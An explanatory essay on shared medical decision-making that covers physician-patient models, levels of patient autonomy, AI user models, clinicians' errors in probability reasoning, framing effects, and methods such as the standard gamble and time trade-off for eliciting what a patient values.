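# User models in shared medical decisions: AI support, the limits of human reasoning and patient autonomy

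## Shared medical decisions and models of the people who make them

In shared decision-making, a patient and a clinician compare the reasonable treatment options and agree on one that fits the patient's informed preferences. The patient has often never faced the disease before, the clinician may know little about the patient's life, and neither can easily combine a dozen uncertain outcomes mentally. Researchers have proposed AI systems to offset these limits. Some of these systems go beyond forecasting the course of a disease and include a user model, a representation of what a particular person wants, believes and is able to work out. The system uses this model to decide what to ask, explain or propose. A model good enough for this could also help the system steer the patient or answer in the patient's place, so the subject draws on the philosophy of autonomy as well as computer science.

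### What makes a decision shared

According to *AI-Simulated Patients for Training Shared Decision-Making*, discussion of the patient's part in treatment choices goes back to the 1950s. A later framework by Charles and colleagues gave shared decision-making four elements: at least two people take part, information flows both ways, they deliberate together, and they agree on a specific decision. In *A Relational Framework for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Shared Decision Making*, Di Palma, De Benedictis and colleagues (2026) add an earlier step, in which patient and professional recognise that there is a decision to make. Agreement need not be final. *Shared Decision-Making. A Primer for Clinicians* describes the aim as a preference for the option that seems best at the time, "left open to review", and putting off the choice as a common intermediate step.

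The approach matters most for preference-sensitive decisions, which are choices between medically reasonable options where the best one depends on what the patient values. Early breast cancer is the usual example. A woman can have the whole breast removed (mastectomy), or have only the tumour and some surrounding tissue removed (lumpectomy) and then undergo radiation. *Associations Between Health Information Sources, Sociodemographic and Clinical Characteristics, and Decision-Making* notes that survival is equivalent. Lumpectomy keeps the breast but requires repeated hospital visits, which mastectomy usually avoids. The choice therefore depends on whether she would mind the visits or the loss of her breast more, which her doctor cannot learn from a scan.

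### Four models of the relationship

How a doctor should find that out and use the answer depends on what one thinks the patient's values are like. *Four Models of the Physician-Patient Relationship* (Emanuel and Emanuel, 1992) describes four ideal types that differ mainly in their view of those values.

| Model | The patient's values | The physician's role | What autonomy means |
|---|---|---|---|
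| Paternalistic | Objective, and shared with the physician | Guardian | Assent to the physician's judgement, now or later |
| Informative | Fixed, and known to the patient | Technical expert | Control over the choice |
| Interpretive | Half-formed and often in conflict | Counsellor | Self-understanding |
| Deliberative | Open to revision through discussion | Friend or teacher | Moral self-development |

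"Four Models of the Physician-Patient Relationship" describes how four kinds of physician would advise the same patient, a 43-year-old woman, recently divorced and newly back at work, who has a 3.5-centimetre breast cancer that has not reached the lymph nodes. The paternalistic physician tells her that lumpectomy with radiation is preferable, has already asked the radiation therapist to see her, and presses for chemotherapy as well. The informative physician tells her that, on the figures of the time, ten-year survival is about 80% with either operation and the chance of recurrence in the breast is 30% to 40% if she skips radiation. This physician adds that the evidence on chemotherapy is disputed and mentions a trial, but makes no recommendation. The interpretive physician listens, then suggests that she wants to fight the cancer but also to keep a healthy self-image and time outside the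 hospital, which points to radiation without chemotherapy, and checks with her that this interpretation is right. The deliberative physician also recommends radiation, but urges her to join the chemotherapy trial, partly because women in earlier trials made her own treatment possible. The last two physicians both attend to her values but disagree about chemotherapy.

Emanuel and Emanuel prefer the deliberative model. Their main objection to the informative model is that people often do not know what they want, and that autonomy includes the capacity to reflect on one's desires and change them, which patients do not exercise when they are only given a list of options. They make the same objection to some advocates of shared decision-making, arguing that if the doctor supplies the facts and the patient supplies the values, this is still the informative model.

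They acknowledge that the deliberative model has its own difficulty, since doctors have no special knowledge of how health ranks against the other things people care about, and a doctor who argues for certain values may slide into paternalism. They reply that persuading differs from imposing, which is true in principle, though a sick patient facing a confident expert may not feel the difference. They also allow that circumstances can justify another model, such as paternalism in an emergency or the informative model in a walk-in clinic where doctor and patient will meet only once.

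### Four senses of autonomy

All four models leave room for patient autonomy, so the principle of respecting autonomy is not enough to choose between them. A finer scale helps, and the bioethicist Bruce Miller proposed one in 1981. *Autonomy* (Miller, 1995) restates it as four levels at which a decision can be autonomous. *A Patient's Trust in Their Doctor* (Rotaru and Oprea, 2015) works through these levels with medical examples.

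*Free action* means acting voluntarily and intentionally. A patient who agrees to a painkiller but unknowingly receives an antibiotic has accepted treatment voluntarily, but did not intend to take an antibiotic. Consent forms mostly protect autonomy in this sense.

*Authenticity* means that the choice fits the person's attitudes, values and plans. An important choice may be inauthentic if it is out of character and nobody can explain it convincingly. Miller cites a man with multiple sclerosis who refused lifesaving treatment after a suicide attempt. His refusal looked autonomous until a psychiatric evaluation found that he had become depressed and withdrawn when his wife and sons began spending time with his mother-in-law, who had inoperable cancer. A known weakness of this test is that people sometimes change their values suddenly and sincerely. *Resolved and unresolved bioethical authenticity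 problems* also points out that bioethicists do not agree on a definition of authenticity.

*Effective deliberation* requires the patient to know that there is a decision to make and what the alternatives and their consequences are, to weigh them, and to choose on that basis. It comes in degrees. According to Rotaru and Oprea, the patient does not need to know what the doctor knows, but deliberation fails altogether if the patient believes the doctor makes all the decisions.

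*Moral reflection* goes deepest: the person examines the values behind the choice and accepts them as their own, or sets about changing them.

A decision can meet some of these and not others. A patient who accepts the recommended treatment without much thought acts freely, and perhaps authentically, but has neither deliberated nor reflected. Similarly, software that explains the options clearly may improve deliberation without helping moral reflection. Software that picks the option closest to the patient's past choices may support authenticity but leave the patient nothing to deliberate about.

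### What a user model contains

User modelling developed in computing, outside medicine. *Interactive AI with a Theory of Mind* (Çelikok, Peltola and colleagues, 2019) describes a user model as the assumptions a system makes, and may learn, about a user's goals, intentions, beliefs and behaviour. A full model of the woman choosing between operations would have four parts. The first is her goals, such as living long and getting back to work soon. The second is her beliefs, including mistaken ones, such as the idea that mastectomy would add years to her life. The third is the limits on her reasoning, such as how many outcomes she can compare at once and how far ahead she plans. The fourth is a rule that gives the probability of each thing she might say or choose, given her goals, beliefs and limits.

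Çelikok, Murena and Kaski (2023), in *Modeling needs user modeling*, argue that a system cannot work out what people want without knowing how they pursue it. Take a patient who pays no attention to a rare complication. She may not mind it much, or she may mind it terribly but have ignored it because it seemed so unlikely. Her behaviour is the same in both cases, so the system can only tell them apart by assuming something about how she reasons. Çelikok and colleagues therefore want the model to treat the user as computationally rational, meaning that the person does as well as limited mental resources allow.

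They also include the user's own picture of the assistant. In the simplest models, the user has no goal and only reacts, which is how most recommendation software treats people. More advanced models include a user who pursues a goal, then one who also sees the AI as pursuing a goal, and finally one who expects the AI to interpret the user's actions. A patient who suspects that a hospital's system favours the cheaper treatment will interpret its suggestions differently from one who trusts it, and a model that omits her view of the system would lead to wrong conclusions about her refusals.

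The direct evidence that such user models help is slight and comes from a word-guessing game. Çelikok, Peltola and colleagues had ten people, none of whom were ill or had anything at stake, each help an AI guess 20 target words by answering yes-or-no questions. The participants did better when the system modelled them as planning their answers with its next question in mind, and the difference was statistically significant after 12 questions.

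Most medical AI contains no user model. A model that estimates the chance of a tumour returning uses facts about the body, and its estimate is the same whether the patient dreads recurrence or is resigned to it. Di Palma and colleagues write that "prediction and preference answer different questions." *Practical applications of methods to incorporate patient preferences into medical decision models* describes some models that use stated preferences alongside the clinical evidence. Even these can treat a preference as just a number somebody enters, whereas a user model is supposed to account for how the patient arrived at it and whether she understood the question.

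### How the system learns about the person

The model is useful only if it changes as the conversation goes on. Çelikok and colleagues (2023) frame assistance as a series of decisions by the AI about what to recommend next. The system observes what the person does, revises its model, chooses something to show or ask, and observes the response. In their scheme the behaviour rule works as what statisticians call a likelihood, which the system combines with its prior assumptions about people by Bayes' rule:

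P(goals, beliefs, limits | response) ∝ P(response | goals, beliefs, limits) × P(goals, beliefs, limits)

In words, an explanation of the person gains credit in proportion to how well it predicted what the person just did.

In an invented example of one turn of the loop, a patient says that she leans towards mastectomy. The system assigns equal probability to two explanations: she wants to avoid weeks of radiation, or she wrongly believes that mastectomy offers longer survival. It then shows her that survival is the same either way. The chance that she will still lean towards mastectomy is 90% if she wants to avoid radiation and 30% if she held the mistaken belief. She still leans towards it, so the probability that she wants to avoid radiation rises from 50% to 75% (0.45 divided by 0.60), and the sensible next step is to ask how she feels about the hospital visits. If she had wavered, the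 system would have had reason to go over the survival figures again.

This loop is hard to run in medicine. Çelikok and colleagues (2023) list scarce data as an open problem even for their main example, chemists designing drugs, who interact with a system at length. A patient may face a given choice only once, and questions that help the system learn about her may be of no use to her. People also change while the system is learning about them, as they come to understand the problem better and sometimes adjust their goals. Hämäläinen, Çelikok and Kaski (2023), in *Differentiable user models*, say that models that simulate human thinking in detail require too much computation for most practical uses, and they propose using a faster approximation instead. The only quick feedback in the loop is the patient's reaction to what she sees, and it may take years to learn whether the choice was a good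 one.

### The case for computational support

*The Ethical Implications of Shared Medical Decision Making* (2021), by Shahar, a physician and medical informatics researcher, argues that shared decisions made without a computer are ethically deficient. The argument has four premises. First, patients and doctors both misjudge probabilities in systematic ways. Second, doctors without training or tools cannot reliably draw out what patients want, partly because the wording of a question shifts the answer. Third, even someone who had the right probabilities and preferences could rarely combine them correctly unaided, a limit that the economist Herbert Simon called bounded rationality. Fourth, computers can combine them, and can help with estimating probabilities and drawing out preferences.

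Shahar concludes from this that a truly authentic choice, in Miller's sense, is "practically impossible without major computational assistance". Paternalism fails because it ignores the patient's preferences and adds the doctor's biases. Informed consent as commonly practised is worse, in this view, because it requires the patient to do something nobody could do, and the result is treated as a choice. Patients are often not fully informed, and they cannot meaningfully consent to consequences they have no way to trace. As evidence of what happens in practice, the paper cites an analysis of 1,057 taped encounters with doctors, of which 9% met the investigators' criteria for complete and informed decision-making.

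The claim covers only what Shahar calls deliberative domains, non-emergency decisions that meet five conditions:

1. More than one option exists.
2. It is possible to elicit the patient's preferences.
3. Those preferences might change which option is best.
4. Medical knowledge exists about how likely the outcomes of each option are.
5. There is enough time to deliberate.

Decisions about high blood pressure treatment and decisions in genetic counselling qualify as shared medical decisions. Decisions about many acute injuries do not, because one treatment is clearly best and, as Miller observes, a doctor can usually assume that the patient wants to be healthy again.

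For decisions that qualify, the paper proposes that a triad of patient, physician and computer work through four steps. In cancer of the larynx, one of its examples, surgery may offer slightly better five-year survival, while radiation preserves the patient's speech. In *elicitation*, the physician, with or without software, finds out how the patient values years of life against the ability to speak, and checks the answers. In *computation*, the machine combines those values with the probabilities of each outcome to find the strategy that serves the patient best. In *interpretation*, the physician explains the result. In *sensitivity analysis*, physician and patient change the inputs to see whether the recommendation holds. If it changes when speech is given only slightly less weight, the patient knows that the choice depends on that judgement and can reconsider it.

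The argument's premises about human weakness are stronger than its case for the machines. Most of the evidence for the machines concerns clinical accuracy and adherence to guidelines. For example, software raised the accuracy of assessing patients after bone-marrow transplants from 57% to 92%, and compliance with treatment guidelines from 49% to 93%. These gains are real, but a clinician can follow a guideline perfectly without learning anything about what the patient wants.

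Shahar also conflates two senses of autonomy, effective deliberation and authenticity. People are bad at weighing many uncertain consequences without help, which limits how effectively they deliberate, but a choice is authentic as long as it fits the person. A singer who refuses to lose her voice chooses authentically even if she can't calculate the consequences. Shahar could reply that a choice fits a person's values only if it serves them, and that when enough risks interact, nobody can see which option does. That seems right for long, branching decisions but wrong for simple ones, so "practically impossible" is too strong.

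### The relational objection

A different worry is that the scheme rests on a mistaken idea of what a good decision is. Emanuel and Emanuel's 1992 argument against the informative model applies to any procedure that takes preferences as an input. If a patient's values are still half-formed, there are no settled preferences to record, and the questions may shape the answers. Emanuel and Emanuel hold that people work out what they want, and whether they ought to want it, in conversation with others who know them well. They also think patients rightly expect care from a doctor, including a recommendation from someone who has understood their situation. On this view, the conversation is part of the decision, and an exact calculation cannot replace it.

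Shahar anticipates some of these objections. The physician stays involved, validates the preferences and explains the result, and the paper presents the scheme as including the important aspects of the interpretive and deliberative models. But within the four steps, revising one's values means changing a setting and seeing how the recommendation changes. None of the steps includes asking whether the patient's preference deserves the weight she gives it, so any moral reflection happens outside the tool. The conversation the objectors have in mind is uncommon, though. Emanuel and Emanuel concede that many doctors lack the training and the paid time for it, and that a hurried doctor may impose personal values while claiming to voice the patient's, so computer support should be compared with the consultations patients actually get.

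User models sharpen the dispute because a system that can predict a patient's preference no longer has to ask for it. Di Palma and colleagues accept the triad as a description of how information now flows, but insist that only the patient and the clinician deliberate. In their framework, AI may suggest what a patient's priorities could be or prompt a useful question. It must not replace what a patient says now, if she is able to say it, because records and past choices reflect earlier circumstances and her values may have changed. No one has yet tested the framework, a synthesis of 21 sources, in a clinic, but its rule for preferences is definite enough to apply to a real system. When the model's estimate and the patient's own words disagree, her words take precedence, and the estimate is at most a reason to ask her again.

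## Where patients' and clinicians' reasoning falls short

Giving priority to what the patient says works well only if she understood the question. She and the clinician have to judge how likely each outcome is, understand and remember the information, predict what she will care about later, and combine these into a choice. People make mistakes at each of these tasks for different reasons. A clearer leaflet would prevent some of the errors without a computer.

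### Judging how likely something is

Eddy (1982), in *Probabilistic reasoning in clinical medicine*, studied how physicians use a mammogram to decide whether a woman with a breast mass needs a biopsy. The textbook problem that grew out of this work concerns routine screening. Of the women who attend, 1% have breast cancer. A woman with cancer has an 80% chance of a positive mammogram (the test's sensitivity), and a woman without it still has a 9.6% chance of one (the false-positive rate). If a woman's mammogram is positive, how likely is it that she has cancer? *Visualizing the Bayesian 2-test case* gives the solution by Bayes' rule:

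P(cancer | positive) = (0.01 × 0.80) / (0.01 × 0.80 + 0.99 × 0.096) = 0.008 / 0.103 ≈ 7.8%

The numerator is the proportion of all screened women who have cancer and test positive. The denominator adds the proportion who are healthy and test positive. Healthy women who test positive outnumber women with cancer who test positive by almost twelve to one, because nearly everyone at a screening clinic is healthy.

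About 95 out of 100 physicians put the probability of cancer after a positive test at around 75%, according to the Association for Psychological Science. Shahar thinks they confuse the chance of a positive test given cancer, which is 80%, with the chance of cancer given a positive test, which is what the patient wants to know. Psychologists call the underlying error base-rate neglect, because the physicians ignore how common the disease is.

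Newer surveys have found much the same. Morgan, Pineles and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing*, asked 553 US primary care practitioners, about half of them still in residency, to read short cases and estimate the chance of disease in each before a test, after a positive result and after a negative one. The table shows their median answers, with the evidence-based range in parentheses.

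| Case | Before the test | After a positive result | After a negative result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia (chest X-ray) | 80% (25–42%) | 95% (46–65%) | 50% (10–19%) |
| Breast cancer (mammogram) | 5% (0.2–0.3%) | 50% (3–9%) | 5% (under 0.05%) |
| Reduced blood flow to the heart (exercise stress test) | 10% (1–4.4%) | 70% (2–11%) | 5% (0.43–2.5%) |
| Urinary tract infection (urine culture) | 20% (0–1%) | 80% (0–8.3%) | 5% (0–0.11%) |

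The practitioners' median estimates are all too high, and some of these errors would affect treatment. Of the practitioners, 72.5% would still prescribe antibiotics for pneumonia after a negative chest X-ray, and 71.1% would prescribe them for a man with a positive urine culture but no pain or difficulty urinating.

The mammogram row resembles Eddy's result, but the cause is partly different. The practitioners thought that 5% of such women had cancer before any test, about twenty times the true figure. Updating correctly from 5% after a positive mammogram gives a probability between 41% and 63%, so an answer of 50% is roughly what sound reasoning produces from a bad starting point. Morgan and colleagues also attribute most of the overestimation to the estimates made before testing. The practitioners updated much less accurately on other test results. A typical practitioner gave a positive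 stress test eight to ten times the weight it deserves, and did not lower the estimated chance of cancer at all after a negative mammogram.

One further question gave clinicians the base rate, describing a disease that affects 1 person in 1,000 and a test that detects every case but is also positive in 5% of healthy people. Among 1,000 people, the test would be positive for the one who is ill and for about 50 who are healthy, so a positive result means about a 2% chance of disease. The median answer was 95%. So clinicians often don't know how common a disease is, and many don't use the figure when they do.

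Ataç, Küçükali and colleagues (2024), in *Family physicians overestimate diagnosis probabilities regardless of the test results*, put similar questions to 414 family physicians in Istanbul and got the same median answer of 95% where the correct answer was 2%. The physicians' estimates were most accurate for COVID-19 after a positive test (99%, compared with 95.4% in the evidence), which Ataç and colleagues attribute to the health ministry's regularly updated guidance. But the physicians still thought a patient with a negative COVID-19 test had a 50% chance of being infected.

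Doctors also disagree with one another. Teaching material from the University of California, San Francisco describes clinicians who read the same case and put the chance of active coronary disease anywhere from 1% to 99%. Most of them gave the competing diagnoses probabilities that added up to far more than 100%.

Questionnaires may understate how well doctors reason at work. Christensen-Szalanski studied physicians while they treated patients with possible pneumonia at an outpatient clinic. They also overestimated the probability of pneumonia, but they could tell more informative symptoms from less informative ones and seemed to use base rates correctly. Doctors who rarely think in percentages may still be good at identifying the sicker patients, but this skill is little help to a patient who asks how likely a disease is.

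Patients have less information than doctors do. In *Overestimation of survival rates of cardiopulmonary resuscitation is associated with higher preferences*, Meier, Vilpert and colleagues used a national survey of 1,469 Swiss adults aged 58 and over. Only 9.3% correctly judged how likely a 70-year-old is to leave hospital alive after resuscitation outside hospital, and 65.2% said they would want resuscitation if their own heart stopped. Those who judged the chance of survival correctly were 18 percentage points more likely to say they would refuse it.

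The survey can't establish that knowing the odds caused the refusals. Wanting resuscitation is also not a mistake, since a small chance of survival may be well worth having when the alternative is death. But many templates for advance directives, in which people record their wishes in case they later become unable to decide, ask about resuscitation directly. The answers don't show whether a "yes" comes from a strong wish to live or from a mistaken belief about the odds of survival.

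### Understanding and remembering what the doctor said

Laws, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Factors associated with patient recall of key information in ambulatory specialty care*, recorded 189 visits by 101 patients to heart and kidney clinics and telephoned the patients about a week after each visit. The patients recalled 49% of the decisions and recommendations accurately without help and another 36% after a prompt. They misremembered the other 15% or could not recall them at all. Patients who had not finished high school recalled 38% without help, compared with 65% for college graduates. Recall was also worse when the clinician did more of the talking. When a visit covered more items, patients with less schooling remembered a smaller share of them, but better-educated patients did not.

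Other studies give different figures, largely because they count different things. In the trial *Does information structuring improve recall of discharge information?*, patients could immediately repeat only 27.8% of the physicians' separate statements. Researchers often say that patients forget 40% to 80% of medical information straight away, but *What factors affect patients' recall of general practitioners' advice?* did not confirm this among people who saw their doctor about a single problem. Patients given four instructions still forgot one or two.

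Some patients also remember advice that nobody gave them. *Safety-netting communication during telephone consultations* compared recorded calls with patients' reports of whether they had been told what to do if they got worse. In the 55 calls that contained such advice, 69% of patients remembered it, but in the 35 calls without any, 37% also said they had received it. So when a clinician asks whether they have already discussed something, a patient may sincerely but wrongly say yes.

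The problem lies partly in patients' memory and partly in what clinicians leave out. In the 189 visits that Laws and colleagues recorded, which covered more than 1,300 decisions and recommendations, clinicians listed the patient's options 15 times. They asked patients to repeat something in their own words, a technique known as teach-back, 10 times. Better memory aids would not help a patient recall alternatives that her doctor never mentioned.

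A patient may also remember a number perfectly but misjudge what it means. *On the Supposed Evidence for Libertarian Paternalism* (Gigerenzer, 2015) gives an example from breast screening. Over ten years, screening lowers deaths from breast cancer from about 5 in 1,000 women to about 4 in 1,000. Leaflets usually call this a 20% reduction, which is correct because 4 is 20% less than 5. But a woman who reads "20%" could easily think that screening saves 20 women in every 100, when it saves one in 1,000. Gigerenzer uses the example to show that institutions cause some of the confusion that researchers blame on people's minds, because an institution that wants to raise attendance has a reason to use the larger number in its leaflets.

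### The same figures in different words

The wording of a figure can change a choice even when people read it correctly. Barbara McNeil and colleagues tested this in *On the elicitation of preferences for alternative therapies* (1982) by asking 238 patients with various chronic conditions, 491 graduate students and 424 physicians to imagine they had lung cancer and choose between surgery and radiation.

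*Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1986) reproduces the wording shown to two groups choosing between surgery and radiation. One group read that of 100 people who have surgery, 90 survive the operation and recovery, 68 are alive after one year and 34 after five years. Of 100 who have radiation, all survive treatment, 77 are alive after one year and 22 after five. The other group read the same statistics as deaths, with 10 people dying during or soon after surgery and none during radiation. Of those who read the survival figures, 18% chose radiation, compared with 44% of those who read the mortality figures.

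Tversky and Kahneman argue that this effect occurs because cutting the risk of immediate death from 10% to zero feels like a bigger gain than raising survival from 90% to 100%. The effect was no smaller among the physicians. McNeil and colleagues also found that people favored surgery more when the treatments were named, and when they were given average life expectancy instead of year-by-year chances.

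Gigerenzer objects to calling such results irrational. A doctor who says "90% survive" may be hinting that surgery is a good idea, and a patient who picks up the hint is listening intelligently. Many framing questions also leave out something the patient needs, such as how many people survive without surgery, so she has to guess it from the wording. This criticism is fair for questions about a single operation, but it fits McNeil's experiment less well, because both groups saw complete figures for both treatments.

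Gigerenzer's other evidence gives more reason to doubt that these results apply in the clinic. A review of 40 framing studies, most of them about imaginary choices, found that people were more willing to have surgery when the figures described survival. But it found no framing effect for medication or immunisation, and none in the studies of real decisions. People may read more carefully, or ask more questions, when the illness is their own.

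To reduce framing effects, Gigerenzer recommends giving both halves of the figure, such as "90 live and 10 die". However, people who see both may not form a preference halfway between those produced by each wording alone. In one experiment summarised in *Communicating treatment risks and benefits to cancer patients*, people who read only the negative wording liked a more toxic but more effective treatment less than people who read the positive wording or both. Training also helps somewhat. After lessons in probability and sampling, Argentine medical students and residents showed smaller framing effects of several kinds, but *Training in statistical analysis reduces the framing effect among medical students* lists attribute framing, in which the wording presents one feature as good or bad, among the hardest to remove.

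### Knowing what one will want later

A patient who knows the exact odds of each outcome still has to imagine living with it, and people tend to expect life with a disability to be much worse than those who live with it say it is. In *Quality of Life Following Spinal Cord Injury* (1994), Gerhart, Koziol-McLain and colleagues asked emergency care staff to imagine having a severe spinal cord injury. Only 18% thought they would be glad to be alive, while 92% of people with such an injury said they were.

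*Ignorance of Hedonic Adaptation to Hemodialysis* (Riis, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2005) found that patients on kidney dialysis were in about as good a mood as healthy people of similar background, though healthy people expected patients' moods to be much worse. The study asked about mood at random moments over a week, when people had less chance to form an overall judgment of their lives, which reduces the worry that ill or injured people overstate their happiness. The usual explanation for the mistaken predictions is that people picture the loss but forget the rest of the day and their own ability to adapt.

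People who adapt to an illness or disability may still have lost something important. Someone can be cheerful on dialysis and still be willing to give up a great deal to have working kidneys. A doctor also can't simply tell a frightened patient that she will get used to it, because the findings are averages and some people don't adapt. But a patient who refuses a treatment because she expects life afterwards to be unbearable is relying on a kind of forecast that is often too bleak.

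Shahar uses a 1981 study as evidence of what patients want. McNeil, Weichselbaum and Pauker interviewed 12 firefighters and 25 business executives about cancer of the larynx, and about 20% would have accepted the lower survival with radiation to keep their voices. Shahar describes them as patients, but they were healthy volunteers guessing what it would be like to lose their speech. The study shows that people differ in how they value their voice against survival, but not whether the same 20% would choose that way after living without normal speech.

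The value people place on a state of health may depend on how they are asked. Johnson, Steffel and Goldstein (2005), in *Making Better Decisions*, compare standard ways of measuring it. One asks for a rating between death and perfect health, and another asks how much risk a person would accept for a cure. The methods are supposed to measure the same thing, but their results often support different treatments.

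Clinicians find it hard to tell what patients want. Mulley, Trimble and Elwyn (2012), in *Stop the Silent Misdiagnosis*, report that doctors believed 71% of breast cancer patients would count keeping the breast as a top priority, but only 7% of patients did. Doctors also expected 96% of patients considering chemotherapy to give top priority to living as long as possible, but 59% did. Shahar notes that clinical thinking about lung cancer usually puts length of life first, but when researchers asked patients facing a treatment choice, five-year survival was not the main goal for some of them. Relatives who have to choose for a patient also misjudge the patient's wishes.

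Doctors could correct errors like these by asking patients what they prefer. But if doctors seldom list the options, as in the clinics that Laws and colleagues recorded, patients have little chance to say which one they want, and the doctor's wrong impression goes uncorrected.

### Putting it all together

A patient who has the right probabilities and knows what she wants still has to combine the two. Decision theorists do this by giving each outcome a utility, a number for how much the person values it. They multiply each utility by the outcome's probability and add up the results.

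Suppose a patient considering the lung cancer figures from McNeil's experiment gives the value 1 to being alive after one year and a further value *k* to being alive after five.

Surgery: 0.68 × 1 + 0.34 × *k*

Radiation: 0.77 × 1 + 0.22 × *k*

Surgery is the better choice for her when *k* is above 0.75, meaning that reaching five years would add more than three-quarters as much value as reaching one year. The calculation is easy on paper, but few people would do it in their heads in a consulting room. It also leaves out the pain, the weeks in hospital and any special dread of dying on the operating table. Each of these would add another term, and later decisions, such as what to do if the cancer returns, would add whole branches.

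People who make decisions one at a time can also end up with a combination that nobody would want. Tversky and Kahneman gave 150 people two choices about money at the same time. One was between a sure $240 and a 25% chance of $1,000, and the other was between a sure loss of $750 and a 75% chance of losing $1,000. Of the participants, 73% took the sure gain and gambled on the loss. Together, those choices give a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. The opposite pair, which 3% picked, gives a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, so it is $10 better whatever happens. When Tversky and Kahneman showed people the combined results, everyone chose the better pair. The study was about money rather than health, but a patient who decides about an operation this month and a drug the next is also choosing a combination without seeing it as one.

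Doctors also misjudge the probability of combined events. Discover's *What happens when medical physicians miscalculate probabilities* describes a survey in which 215 physicians estimated the chance of two events occurring together and then of each one separately. Physicians committed the conjunction fallacy by rating the two events together as more likely than one of them alone, which is mathematically impossible.

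*Artificial Intelligence Should Genuinely Support Clinical Reasoning and Decision Making* (Sokol, Fackler and Vogt, 2025) attributes most diagnostic errors to faulty judgement under conditions such as time pressure and uncertainty, and relatively few to missing knowledge. It names two biases as the most common causes: anchoring (holding on to a first impression despite later evidence) and premature closure (settling on an answer before looking at everything relevant). Both seem to be more common among experts.

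Better probability estimates do not always change treatment. Shahar cites a study in which researchers taught physicians to judge the probability of streptococcal throat infection more accurately, but the physicians' treatment decisions stayed the same. They may have had other reasons for prescribing, or they may never have based their decisions on the probability.

### How far better presentation helps

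Gigerenzer thinks psychologists have drawn too gloomy a conclusion from all this, and the mammography problem is the best evidence for his view. The problem becomes much easier when it is stated in natural frequencies, which are plain counts of people, as in this version from *Tversky and Kahneman's Cognitive Illusions*. Of 10,000 women who attend screening, 100 have breast cancer, and 80 of those test positive. Of the 9,900 without it, 950 test positive. So 80 of the 1,030 women with a positive mammogram have cancer, or about 7.8%.

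The arithmetic is the same as before, but most of it is already done. In the original version, the 80% refers to a small group and the 9.6% to a group 99 times as large, yet the two figures look directly comparable. Counts show the group sizes, so the reader only has to see how many of the women who tested positive are ill.

Teaching people to turn percentages into natural frequencies can greatly improve their reasoning. When Gigerenzer and colleagues gave 160 gynaecologists the problem in percentages, 21% found the right answer. After a training session on the conversion, 87% did. In another study, people who had learned the method in under two hours showed no sign of forgetting it three months later. Most sixth-graders in a Beijing study could solve such problems in natural frequencies, but none of the children in the study could solve them in percentages.

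Natural frequencies help people in general less than they helped the gynaecologists. *Tversky and Kahneman's Cognitive Illusions* cites a meta-analysis of 35 studies in which, even with natural frequencies, only about 24% of people solved problems of this kind, compared with 4% with percentages. The gynaecologists had also been trained in the method, which probably explains much of the difference. Pictures may help more than numbers of any kind. Ataç and colleagues mention an experiment in which 8% of estimates were successful when the information was given as sensitivity and specificity, and 73% when it was given as a graph.

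Gigerenzer is right that base-rate neglect is largely a problem of presentation, at least where someone supplies the base rate. Natural frequencies alone can't help a doctor who wrongly believes that 5% of women at screening have cancer, since the doctor would start with 500 women in 10,000 instead of 20 or 30. A printed or computer display with the correct counts would fix that too. Absolute numbers clear up the confusion over a "20% reduction", and giving both survival and mortality at least removes the one-sided wording.

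Better presentation does less to improve memory. *Role of procedure-specific consent forms in clinical practice* reviews studies of whether patients remember the risks of surgery better when given a form written for their own operation. In the most reliable trial, the average number of risks recalled rose from 0.67 to 1.43, but the other studies found either no improvement or better recall with the general form. Patients who can look the figures up at home have less need to remember them, but they have to keep the page and be able to read it.

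Clear statistics help least with predicting how a patient would experience an outcome. They can show how many people lose their voice, but not what that would be like for her or what she cares about. Accounts from people who live with the outcome could help her predict this experience, and the doctor could correct a mistaken impression of her priorities by asking her directly.

The case for using a computer is strongest when many figures have to be combined, because most people could not do the calculation for a long series of decisions even with every figure clearly displayed. In Tversky and Kahneman's money problem, too, people chose well only after someone had done the combining for them. Gigerenzer argues, however, that calculating the best option works when the probabilities are known, as in roulette, but in much of health care they are not. This limits computers as much as people. In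 an example from investment, splitting money equally between the available options, with no estimates, did better than a Nobel Prize-winning optimisation method in six out of seven tests, because that method depended on unreliable estimates. A treatment recommendation based on unreliable survival figures could go wrong in the same way, and people with automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine even when it is mistaken, might not notice.

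## Learning what a patient values

Survival figures come from trials and registries, but how much a patient would mind losing her voice has to come from her, and she may never have thought about it. Health researchers have three established ways of turning such an attitude into a number that a computer can use. More recently, they have tested whether large language models (LLMs), AI models that are trained on text and can hold a conversation, can infer the attitude from a person's choices or writing.

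### A choice between survival and speech

Suppose a patient has throat cancer. All the numbers in this example are invented. Surgery gives her a 60% chance of survival but costs her the voice. Radiation gives her a 40% chance and keeps it. Death counts as 0 and life with her voice as 1. Life without it has a value between them, *q*, which depends on her. The expected utility of each treatment, its values weighted by their probabilities, is then:

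Surgery: 0.60 × *q* + 0.40 × 0 = 0.60*q*

Radiation: 0.40 × 1 + 0.60 × 0 = 0.40

Surgery is better for her only if 0.60*q* is more than 0.40, so *q* must exceed about 0.67. If life without a voice is worth 0.8 to her, surgery scores 0.48, which is higher than radiation's 0.40. If it is worth 0.5, surgery scores only 0.30, and radiation is better for her even though it makes her more likely to die.

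How precisely *q* needs to be measured depends on how far it is from the threshold. A patient who would clearly put *q* above 0.9 needs no finer measurement, but for one who hesitates between 0.6 and 0.7, a small measurement error can reverse the recommendation.

### Asking for the number

The standard gamble measures *q* almost directly. An interviewer describes life without a voice and asks the patient to choose between living that way for certain and taking an imaginary treatment that restores her voice with probability *p* and otherwise kills her at once. She would probably take the treatment at 99% and refuse it at 30%. The interviewer moves *p* up and down until she cannot decide. *Cognitive impairment and preferences for current health* calls this the ping-pong technique, and its software showed the risk of death by blacking out part of a grid of 100 faces. If the patient cannot decide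 at 80%, the two options must be worth the same to her, so *q* = 0.80 × 1 + 0.20 × 0 = 0.80. The method assumes that she weighs risks as expected utility theory prescribes.

The time trade-off leaves chance out. The patient compares ten years without a voice with a shorter life in which she keeps it, and the interviewer varies the shorter life until she is indifferent. If seven years with her voice are as good to her as ten without it, *q* is 7/10, or 0.70. This assumes that every year counts equally, so someone who would give up three years out of ten would also give up six out of 20. But a mother who wants to see her child finish school in five years might give up none of a five-year life and several years of a 20-year one. According to *The time horizon matters*, most studies seem to use ten years, however long the patient is expected to live.

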